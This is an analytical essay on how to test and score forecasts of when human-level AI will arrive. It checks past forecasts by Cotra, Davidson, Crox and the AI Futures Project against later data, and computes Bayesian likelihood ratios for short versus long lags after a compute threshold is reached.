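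The relevant correlation is between the differences in the two forecasters' scores on different questions. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, and one forecaster leads by an average of 0.2 over 20 questions. If the questions were independent, the standard error would be 0.09 and the lead would be fairly convincing. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 0.29 and the lead could easily be luck. Costa's audit has a related weakness, because by his calculation its 71 results amount to only 1.85 equally represented sources.

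The simplest remedy is to group similar questions, average within each group and then average the groups. For example, 17 of the 20 questions might be about coding, with one each about chip prices, legal work and puzzles. If the coding questions have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and every other pair has 0.1, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Equivalent number of independent questions |
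|---|---|
| Average all 20 equally | 2.4 |
| Average the coding questions first, then the four groups | 3.4 |
| Use the best possible weights | 3.6 |

Grouping correlated questions is a better default than weighting them. Even ideal weights are hardly better than grouping, and nobody knows the correlations well enough in advance to calculate the weights. Choosing the weights afterwards would also let the judge favour one side. Choosing more varied questions in the first place helps more than either method.

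Scoring joint forecasts tests whether forecasters understand that the questions are linked. Forecasters can't give a probability for each of the million or so possible combinations of 20 answers, but they can forecast how many of the 20 will resolve yes. Someone who gives each question 50% and treats them as independent implies a 0.02% chance of 18 or more. Another forecaster with the same 50% on each question might expect a common cause and give 15%. If 19 resolve yes, their log scores for that range are 8.5 and 1.9 (lower is better), although their scores on the separate questions are identical. Joint scoring therefore exposes overconfidence that separate scoring misses, but it doesn't create more evidence, since the 19 successes may all have the same cause.

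### A baseline to beat

A forecaster can get an excellent Brier score by predicting that unlikely things won't happen, so anyone judging the score needs to know how well a simple rule would have done on the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament on global risks, including AI. Individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about improbable events or slow-moving quantities. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

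Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States gave a similar result over short periods. Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2021) found that no team beat a simple statistical benchmark one week ahead, though some did at three and four weeks. An equally weighted average of all the teams was among the best forecasts. Judgement may add little while a trend holds and more once the trend has had time to change, so a judge should report results separately for one, two and three years ahead. Each camp's median forecast is also worth scoring, alongside its members' individual forecasts.

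For AI, the baseline should be trend extrapolation, because a forecast of "no change" is too easy to beat. The baseline also has to give probabilities. For example, the time horizon would double 6 times in two years if its doubling time were four months, and 3.4 times if it were seven months. A baseline might centre on 4.7 doublings with a standard deviation of 1.3, which would give a 41% chance of at least five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. The designer should fix the data and the formula before the test starts, since a trend fitted afterwards will always look good.

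The relative score should be the baseline's score minus the forecaster's. Dividing the forecaster's score by the baseline's on each question would give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. If the baseline says 10%, its Brier score is 0.01 when the event doesn't happen and 0.81 when it does, so dividing makes the forecaster's squared error count 81 times as much when the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who believed the chance was 30% would then get the best expected score by saying 0.5%.

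A test of the claim should also check whether its supporters predict better than a baseline that extends past trends. If compute and time horizons both keep growing at their old rates, supporters who predicted this will score well, but so will anyone who simply extended the trends. Supporters deserve extra credit only where their reasoning led to a different prediction from the baseline, as it should when compute growth slows.

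### Does short-run accuracy carry over?

Forecasters who do well over two years may do badly over ten. The best direct evidence comes from Tetlock and colleagues, who in 2022 scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. The forecasts covered which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years.

On nuclear proliferation, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other well-educated forecasters. Their error grew slowly, from about 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25. On borders, the specialists did no better than the others (0.097 and 0.092), and errors grew two and a half times as fast. Accuracy can evidently last for decades on some subjects. But the researchers picked slow-moving variables so that forecasters would have a chance of being accurate, and they warn against drawing broad conclusions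 from such small samples. The arrival of human-level AI is a one-off event, with no record of similar cases from which to calculate a base rate.

In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Muehlhauser found little broader evidence he could use. Most old forecasts were too vague to check, gave no probabilities or had no baseline for comparison, and many forecasting exercises seem to have had no plan for checking the answers. He found no study that avoided these problems and scored a large, varied set of forecasts over ten years or more. His main evidence on how accuracy changes with time came from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which most questions closed within six months. Its best forecasters were about as accurate 375 days before a question closed as at 125 days, while ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at 375 days. Muehlhauser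 thinks this is compatible with the best forecasters' accuracy falling "fairly slowly" over longer periods, but going from one year to ten is a big extrapolation.

In the 2022 tournament, participants who were more accurate on the short-run questions didn't hold consistently different views about long-term risks from those who were less accurate. Picking out the best short-run forecasters therefore wouldn't have settled the argument. This doesn't show that short-run accuracy is useless, because nobody knows yet whose long-term views are right. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute will be able to compare participants' accuracy at about three years with their accuracy at about eight.

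Supporters of short-run scoring can reasonably reply that it tests a claim and doesn't depend on anyone's general forecasting talent. If old recipes stop improving with compute, the scaling version loses one of its premises, however good or bad its supporters are at forecasting. But as with the retraining experiment, failures are more informative than successes. A supporter of the scaling version could be right about every benchmark until 2029 and still be wrong that benchmarks lead to human-level AI, and many people who think an idea is missing also expect benchmark scores to keep rising for a while. Short-run success should therefore count for little unless the two camps had made different predictions.

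The test can also measure how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. If everyone forecasts the same series one, two, three, five and ten years ahead, the judge can see by year three whether errors are growing quickly. Tetlock and colleagues tentatively suggest that accuracy declines more slowly for people who do well early on. They also propose that rival camps take turns nominating questions they expect the other side to get wrong, and state beforehand how far each result would change their minds.

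For outcomes too distant to score, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes supplementing accuracy scores with reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. This gives quick feedback but is a poor way to judge whether human-level AI soon follows enough compute, because if most forecasters are wrong about that, the highest scores go to those who best predict the wrong answer.

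### Disputed outcomes and judges

In a 1964 forecast that Muehlhauser discusses, automation was expected to have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Nobody can say whether that came true, because it is unclear whether a chess program would count. Tetlock and colleagues check for such wording with the clairvoyance test, which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer the question without asking what it means.

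Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to score. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000, but the two sources researchers used to check it disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and older. Each question should therefore name the source that will be used to score it, a backup source and, if it involves a benchmark, the benchmark's version.

When a question requires judgement, forecasters can predict a named person's verdict. For one question in the 2022 tournament, they predict whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. This is easy to resolve, but forecasters have to predict his opinions as well as the technology, and he might decline to answer. Open Philanthropy describes a more reliable arrangement for a Metaculus question about a disputed energy technology. Two named people would decide by a fixed date, and if they disagreed,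 a panel of three physicists would vote. For the fast-follow claim, the judges should have no financial interest in an AI company and no forecasts of their own in the test. They should also publish each verdict before anyone calculates the scores.

Some disputes will remain, so the judge should score doubtful cases both ways and check whether the result changes. Tetlock and colleagues did this with several outcomes. Counting the border between China and India as changed raised the average 25-year Brier score from 0.15 to 0.17, but by about the same amount for specialists and others. If one disputed question changes the ranking, the judge should report a tie.

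### Revised forecasts and missing ones

People should be able to revise their forecasts as evidence comes in, but scoring only the last forecast would reward waiting. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival within three years, cuts it to 20% halfway through, and nothing arrives. The final forecast alone scores 0.04. Averaging over the whole period gives 0.20, which is fairer to someone who said 20% from the start. If a question closes early because the event has happened, the remaining days score zero and the judge still divides by the full planned length. Dividing by the shorter period would give each day's forecast more weight when the answer is yes, so people would gain by overstating the probability.

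As with a revised compute threshold, the original forecast should also keep its own score. The later forecasts mainly show how well somebody learns.

Selective reporting can make guesswork look like skill. If 100 people each make five predictions by tossing a coin, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them gets all five right, and that person's record is likely to get the most attention. The remedy is to put every forecast in a public, dated register before the test begins and to publish all the results together, including misses and voided questions. If a forecaster skips a question, the judge can fill in the baseline's probability, so that the forecaster gains nothing relative to the baseline by skipping hard questions.

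## What happened when earlier forecasts were checked

Several forecasts that linked AI's arrival to computing power are now old enough to check in part. The final events they predicted have not occurred, so reviewers have compared the forecasts' inputs and early milestones with what happened. Their results depend partly on how they made the comparison.

### Cotra's inputs

Cotra's 2020 report combined a compute requirement, taken from the biological anchors, with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, and gave a median date for AGI in the early 2050s. In February 2026, Scott Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten compared those forecasts with Epoch AI's later estimates. Cotra had been roughly right about spending and chip prices, but she had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the later estimate was 200%.

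Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from the fall in compute needed to match AlexNet, which implies an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She lowered this rate for two reasons. Researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has built, and such a model might need progress on several problems at once. On a log scale, this adjustment accounts for about 30% of her error. The rest arose because the AlexNet rate was also too low. Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her forecasting model.

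Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress showed up decades before the predicted date. Over three years, Cotra's figure of 30% a year makes algorithms 2.2 times as efficient, while threefold progress a year makes them 27 times as efficient. Measurements of algorithmic progress are poor, but even the bottom of Epoch AI's 80% interval, twofold a year, is well above Cotra's figure. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data and guessed correctly that progress would be faster. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for important inputs instead of ranges. According to Alexander, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

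### Why the published growth rates differ

Alexander says that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold. He cites *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 LessWrong post that he attributes to John Crox, but the post gives about 2.5-fold for Davidson's model and 12-fold for the later data.

The two higher figures differ because Alexander uses 3.6-fold growth in physical compute and Crox uses about fourfold. Both include a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. The lower figures are harder to reconcile. In Davidson's original settings, physical compute grows about 1.9-fold a year and algorithms improve about 1.25-fold, for a combined 2.4-fold. Alexander's 3.6 matches Epoch AI's figure for physical compute alone, so he may have taken it from the wrong row of his table.

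The difference matters because growth compounds. Alexander describes the model as covering twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. At constant growth from 2020, that would take:

| Growth per year | Where the figure comes from | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | Davidson's original model, according to Crox | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6x | Cotra and Davidson, according to Alexander | 22 | 2042 |
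| 10.7x | Later data, according to Alexander | 12 | 2032 |
| 12x | Later data, according to Crox | 11 | 2031 |

Using 2.5 instead of 3.6 shifts the date by eight or nine years, while using 10.7 instead of 12 hardly affects it. The 2.5 figure also fits Cotra's median better, although her model didn't assume constant growth.

The share of the error that came from algorithms also depends on what the original forecast was. If it was 3.6-fold, algorithmic progress explains 77% of the gap on a log scale. If it was 2.5-fold, algorithmic progress explains only 57%, and the forecast for physical compute was badly wrong too. Over five years, 1.9-fold annual growth multiplies compute by 25, while 3.6-fold annual growth multiplies it by about 600. Forecasts of spending and prices can each be roughly right and still produce a large error when multiplied, especially since neither forecaster allowed for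 longer training runs.

### Agreement with current expectations

Alexander writes that, with the growth rates corrected, the model predicts AGI in 2030, which "matches the current vibes". But according to *Takeoff speeds update*, faster growth alone moves Davidson's date only to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from lowering the compute requirement. A similar model from Epoch AI used newer data than Cotra's and estimated the compute requirement from scaling laws instead of biology. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that this model's default inputs gave a median of 2036.

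Agreement with current forecasts would not confirm the model. Many forecasters use the same Epoch AI data and read each other's models, so their dates aren't independent. The result also depends on which forecasters are used for comparison. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 gave a median of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Cotra's original forecast almost exactly matches that median, while the corrected version is 20 years earlier.

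Critics of the anchors also object to how Cotra combined them. Rough estimates often work because errors partly cancel. If a calculation multiplies five numbers, each typically wrong by a factor of two, the answer will typically be wrong by a factor of less than five. But if one of the five is wrong by a factor of 1,000, estimating the other four carefully barely improves the answer. The evolution anchor consists almost entirely of computation by nematode worms, which may have nothing to do with how hard it is to build an intelligent machine.

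Astral Codex Ten replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast. This shows that the strange anchors did little harm, but not that the remaining one is right. Averaging reduces error when each method is a noisy measurement of the same quantity, but not when the methods are unrelated to that quantity.

The other dispute is about whether reasoning models are the kind of new approach that Yudkowsky expected to make Cotra's calculations irrelevant. Alexander thinks the gains from using more compute to answer questions are too small to count. But GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while earlier generations typically used about 100 times as much as their predecessors, so progress continued with much less growth in the model's main input. Defenders of the anchors can reply that this was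 a one-off gain, because answering a question with ever more compute soon costs more than paying a person.

Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress has failed, but her estimate of the compute required is still untested. It is therefore too early to judge some critics' claim that Yudkowsky was right about the date and Cotra was wrong.

### How Davidson's date moved from 2040 to 2030

Davidson's model adds feedback to Cotra's approach. As AI becomes able to do more of the economy's work, it attracts investment and speeds up research. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* says he originally forecast about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. The second threshold means that AI could do everything people were paid to do in 2020, at a competitive cost and with at most a year of engineering work for each task.

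Crox made two changes, whose effects *Takeoff speeds update* reports separately:

| Version of the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The published date of about 2030 is the average of three scenarios, which put full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035.

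The first change is based on measured trends, but the second is much more speculative. Crox estimated that AI systems of late 2024 had about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, in 2022 terms, and could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's model assumes that going from 1% to 100% automation takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. From these figures, Crox calculated that full automation would need 2 × 10^32 FLOP, 1/5,000 of the original estimate of 10^36.

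Crox acknowledges that the 2.5% is hard to establish from data, and he gives a range of 1% to 10%. The remaining gap is just as uncertain. In his conservative scenario, the gap is a hundred million instead of a million, and the requirement rises to 10^35. A supporter makes a new claim by lowering a threshold because AI seems more capable than expected, or by raising it after a forecast fails.

### Crox's predictions for 2025 and 2026

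Crox also described what each scenario implied for the next few years. For his central scenario, the predictions for the end of 2025 turned out as follows:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic probably reaches its AI Safety Level 3, a company threshold that requires stronger safeguards | Correct |
| Revenue at frontier AI companies grows three- to tenfold | Correct, at about 4.8-fold |
| OpenAI releases o4 but not o5 | Unclear, because it called its next flagship GPT-5 |
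| AI can automate very roughly 10% of AI research tasks | No agreed measure |

The revenue figure comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which compares about $6.4 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2024 with $30.4 billion a year later. Nobody can score the prediction about research tasks, which matters most for Crox's date.

His updated model also predicted that the "GPT" of 2025 would use about ten times GPT-4's training compute. GPT-4 used about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 17 times that amount, while GPT-5 used far less than ten times. Whether the prediction was too low or too high therefore depends on which company's model it is compared with.

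The aggressive scenario was easier to test. It predicted that by about the end of 2025, AI would saturate nearly all the cognitive benchmarks published by 2024 or conclusively beat human researchers on them, and that revenue would grow at least tenfold. AI passed the human baseline on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, but the best score on FrontierMath was 40.7%, and revenue fell well short. This gave evidence against the scenario a year before its date for full automation. Forecasters should state early milestones for each scenario, because the average date of 2030 alone would still have seemed unaffected by these results.

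For the end of 2026, the central scenario predicted that AI could automate at least 20% of AI research tasks, that investment would surge, and that most of society would "wake up" to AGI. The large technology companies' spending fits the investment prediction. There is still no measure of the share of research tasks AI could automate. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed at 46% of its research tasks lasting two to four hours, but this doesn't cover the tasks it doesn't give them. The prediction about society looks wrong so far if the test is a survey of whether Americans name technology as the country's most important problem. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that the survey still showed no increase by August 2026. Crox also expected mass layoffs in some industries but didn't say how many, so a judge couldn't score that prediction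 either.

### AI 2027 and the choice of average

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over coding and then AI research during 2027. Ten months later, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave each of the scenario's early predictions a pace score, where 1 means reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast.

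For example, the scenario had the leading company's valuation rising from $300 billion to $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, so the rise took six months instead of the predicted two. But its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace when they averaged by category. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which grew mostly as predicted. If all seven had matched the scenario's pace exactly, the other eight would have to average 53% to give a mean of 75%. Counting compute as one of five equal categories would then lower the overall average to about 62%.

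This choice affects the revised forecast. Slowing the scenario to 65% of its original pace would move superintelligence from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it would arrive in mid-2028.

Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the category average because they are mainly uncertain about how much capability a given amount of compute produces, and they can measure capability directly. That is sensible for predicting a date, but either average hides the most useful result for testing the fast-follow claim. If compute stayed on schedule while capabilities fell behind, compute produced less capability than the scenario assumed. The evidence is weak, partly because nobody outside the companies knows the size of the largest training runs. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, so that part of the compute forecast may also have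 been behind.

Some individual grades also depend on which version of the forecast the grader compares with reality. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that matched the scenario's timetable, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the published graph, which contained an error. The forecast readers saw was therefore too fast, although the one the model implied was almost exactly right. A judge should score what the forecaster published and report the corrected version separately.

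The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's later audit suggests that faulty tests could have limited even a perfect programmer to about 84%, so part of the predicted rise may have been impossible, though the prediction was still well off.

### Forecasters grading themselves

The AI Futures Project deserves credit for publishing the misses in *AI 2027*, but it chose which predictions to grade, how to measure them and how to average the results. These choices don't always work in its favour. *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025, before METR's trial found that AI tools slowed some programmers down. The project's estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year, which made progress look very slow. In a reply to readers, the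 project said this arguably made the grade too harsh.

By August 2026, the group put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, up from 65%. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions, left out the prediction for the largest Chinese company's compute because there was too little data, and graded the speed-up of research inside and outside companies separately. The rise might therefore reflect faster progress, the change in questions, or both. Grading the original questions every time and reporting newer ones separately would show whether progress had sped up.

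The scenario's biggest error was its prediction about public attention to AI. One author suggested in the comments that it might have been better to exclude the topic, since public attention doesn't speed up AI progress. This is a good reason to leave it out of a forecast of capabilities, but a forecaster has to decide that before seeing the result, because removing it afterwards would have raised the score.

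The same update uses coding speed-ups, company revenue and time horizons to predict when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, but he chose the inputs for each one. The authors tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

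Changes in measurement can move these dates too. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of the switch to METR's new task set, which had itself shortened the measured doubling time.

### Experts and superforecasters

Independent panels avoid self-grading. The 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute included 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts. On AI, both groups gave low probabilities to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

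| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four questions were independent, the outcomes would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But faster progress in language models could explain all four outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, the four questions carry about as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and the ratio falls to about 5.

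Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts did better on AI but not on other subjects, such as climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. They may have done better on AI because they understood it better, or because they were optimistic about technology in general and AI happened to advance quickly.

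The tournament will give a more direct comparison in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%.

### A 14% forecast and a 33% result

Experts were still underestimating benchmark scores at the end of 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from November and December of that year that included the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

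The forecast was probably too low, but we can't tell by how much from this result alone. Five years of expected progress seemed to happen almost at once, though a commenter pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The leading models at the time of the survey had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, luck matters, especially when the question counts the best score by any model. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 problems about 5% of the time. If ten such models each had an independent try, there would be a 39% chance that at least one would solve five or more.

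A later survey allows a better comparison with a trend. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours at the start of the survey to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes, so most of the expected rise had appeared within three weeks.

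Experts gave a median date of 2030 for an 80% horizon of eight hours, and superforecasters gave 2028. If the horizon doubled every seven months from the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. The superforecasters had been more sceptical than the experts in 2022, but they now predicted faster progress on this measure and an earlier arrival of AGI, so neither group is consistently more sceptical.

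### What a more accurate panel still couldn't settle

People who already expect rapid progress don't always overestimate it. Epoch AI analysed an online survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were close on several benchmarks:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
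| RE-Bench (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Some of these results are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench score covers five of the seven tasks, and stronger, untested models might have done better. The revenue forecast started from an outdated figure, but even tripling the updated figure, in line with the growth that the more optimistic respondents expected, would have given only about $19 billion.

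The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for persuasion. OpenAI removed that category in April, so the organisers couldn't score the answers. A company can therefore determine whether forecasts about its own ratings can be scored.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree largely about how much people can learn from benchmark scores about progress towards human-level AI, so even a perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores wouldn't have shown which of them was right.

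## What 2, 5 and 10 years can show

People can agree about benchmark scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. A judge therefore also needs to know how strongly its arrival or absence counts as evidence for or against the claim. That depends mainly on how many years have passed since compute reached the threshold.

### From a likelihood ratio to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the change that evidence should make to the odds between two hypotheses:

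new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, illustrates this with a man who claims he can make coins land tails by asking them to. He asks 1,000 coins, and 527 land tails. That result is 4.3 times as probable if he raises the chance of tails to 52.5% as it is if the coins are fair. People should therefore multiply their odds on his claim by 4.3, whatever odds they began with. Someone who began at even odds should now favour the claim by 4.3 to 1, and someone who began at a million to one against it should still be at about 235,000 to one against.

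For the fast-follow claim, suppose the median lag is 3 years under the fast hypothesis and 30 under the slow one. Suppose also that both lags are exponential, so the chance of arrival in the coming year stays the same however long people have already waited. The chance of no arrival after t years is then 2^(−t/3) under the fast hypothesis and 2^(−t/30) under the slow one. The last column of each table shows what a reader who started at even odds should then believe.

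| Years since the threshold | No arrival, if fast | No arrival, if slow | Ratio favouring slow | New probability of fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 95% | 1.5 | 40% |
| 5 | 31% | 89% | 2.8 | 26% |
| 10 | 10% | 79% | 8 | 11% |

| Years since the threshold | Arrival, if fast | Arrival, if slow | Ratio favouring fast | New probability of fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 4.5% | 8.2 | 89% |
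| 5 | 69% | 11% | 6.3 | 86% |
| 10 | 90% | 21% | 4.4 | 81% |

Two years without human-level AI would barely count against the fast hypothesis, because that outcome has a 63% chance if the hypothesis is true. Ten years would count against it much more, but not enough to make everyone agree. A reader who started 90% sure of the fast hypothesis would still be 53% sure, while one who started 10% sure would be down to 1.4%.

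The second table shows what a judge should conclude from knowing only that human-level AI arrived by a given date. In practice the judge will know the year of arrival and should use it. Arrival in the first year favours the fast hypothesis by 9 to 1, but arrival in the tenth year favours it by only 1.4 to 1, because under that hypothesis human-level AI would probably have arrived earlier.

### When the threshold is uncertain

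These ratios depend on the number of years since compute reached the threshold, which may be far fewer than ten in a ten-year test. A threshold of 10^30 FLOP, for example, would leave about six years after the first developer reached it. If human-level AI doesn't arrive in those six years, the ratio is 3.5 in favour of the slow hypothesis. If the count starts only when a third developer reaches the threshold, and four years remain, the ratio is 2.3.

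The evidence is weaker still if nobody knows whether compute has reached the threshold. Suppose there is a 50% chance that compute stays below the threshold for all ten years, and that otherwise it reaches the threshold at the start. Suppose also that arrivals before the threshold is reached don't count. The chance of no arrival is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 55% under the fast hypothesis and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.79 = 90% under the slow one. Ten years without arrival therefore favour the slow hypothesis by a factor of only 1.6, and a reader who began at even odds would still give the fast hypothesis a 38% chance. Waiting longer hardly helps, because the ratio can't exceed 2 if there is a 50% chance that compute never reaches the threshold.

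A claim with a written threshold mostly avoids this problem. The judge will know whether compute reached the threshold, so the ratio after ten years is 8 if it did and 1 if it didn't. The ratio of 1.6 applies to the vaguer claim that some amount of compute is enough, because nobody can observe whether the right amount was available. The uncertainty doesn't weaken the evidence from an arrival in this example, because it lowers the chance of a counted arrival by the same factor under both hypotheses.

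Another way to handle an unknown threshold is to count increases in compute instead of years. In Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, each year without AGI since 1956 can count as a failed trial, but so can each small increase in the compute that developers use. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes a compute trial as a 1% rise in the largest amount used so far. If compute grows fivefold a year, there are about 160 such trials a year; if it grows 2.3-fold, there are about 84. A slowdown from the first rate to the second would mean that each year provides only about half as much evidence about whether some larger amount would be enough.

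The choice of trial also affects forecasts. As of 2020, Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when trials were defined by calendar years and 15% when they were defined by compute. He left out evidence about how good AI systems already were, so neither figure is a current forecast.

### Other medians and shapes

The exponential shape and the medians of 3 and 30 years are only examples. Each row of the next table changes one assumption and shows the ratios after 2, 5 and 10 years.

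| Version | No arrival, favouring slow | Arrival, favouring fast |
|---|---|---|
| Original: medians of 3 and 30 years | 1.5, 2.8, 8.0 | 8.2, 6.3, 4.4 |
| Fast median of 5 years | 1.3, 1.8, 3.2 | 5.4, 4.6, 3.6 |
| Slow median of 15 years | 1.4, 2.5, 6.3 | 4.2, 3.3, 2.4 |
| Slow median of 60 years | 1.6, 3.0, 9.0 | 16, 12, 8.3 |
| Two-year delay before either lag begins | 1.0, 1.9, 5.3 | none, 7.5, 5.0 |
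| Yearly chance unknown | 1.6, 2.3, 3.3 | 6.4, 4.4, 3.1 |

The delay row assumes the clock starts when chips become available, before anyone has built a data centre or trained a model with them. Whitfill and colleagues point out that some delay between obtaining compute and deploying models is unavoidable, since training alone takes time. With a two-year delay, two years without human-level AI are not evidence for either hypothesis, because both predict that result.

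The last row borrows Davidson's method. He assumes that the chance of success per trial is constant but that nobody knows what it is, so each failure suggests that it is lower than people thought. After N failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (N + m)

where 1/m is the chance given to the first trial. A median of 3 years corresponds to m = 4, so the yearly chance starts at 1 in 4 and falls to 1 in 14 after ten failures. For a median of 30 years, m is 31, and ten failures lower the chance only from 1 in 31 to 1 in 41. A supporter who reasons this way has admitted from the start that the lag might be long, so a long wait counts less against them.

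The size of the update also depends on how confident people were in their first estimate. In Epoch AI's example, a forecaster starts with a 1 in 100 chance of success per trial and then sees 100 failures. The estimate should fall to 1 in 200 if the forecaster was unsure of it, but only to 1 in 110 if it rested on ten times as much evidence. Each side should therefore register both its median and how confident it is in that median.

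The yearly chance could also fall because conditions change. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that AGI timelines are "very lognormal". He expects the yearly chance of AGI to drop sharply after 2030, because training compute can't keep growing more than fourfold a year beyond this decade and the easy algorithmic discoveries will run out. A supporter who agrees should expect either a short lag or a very long one, and should register that prediction before the test.

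Two conclusions hold in every row. Two years without arrival favour the slow hypothesis by at most 1.6 to 1, so a reader who began at even odds should still give the fast hypothesis a probability of at least 39%. Arrival within five years favours the fast hypothesis by more than 3 to 1. The ratio of 8 for ten years without arrival is much less secure, because it ranges from 3.2 to 9.0 across the rows. That range would leave the same reader with a probability anywhere between 10% and 24%.

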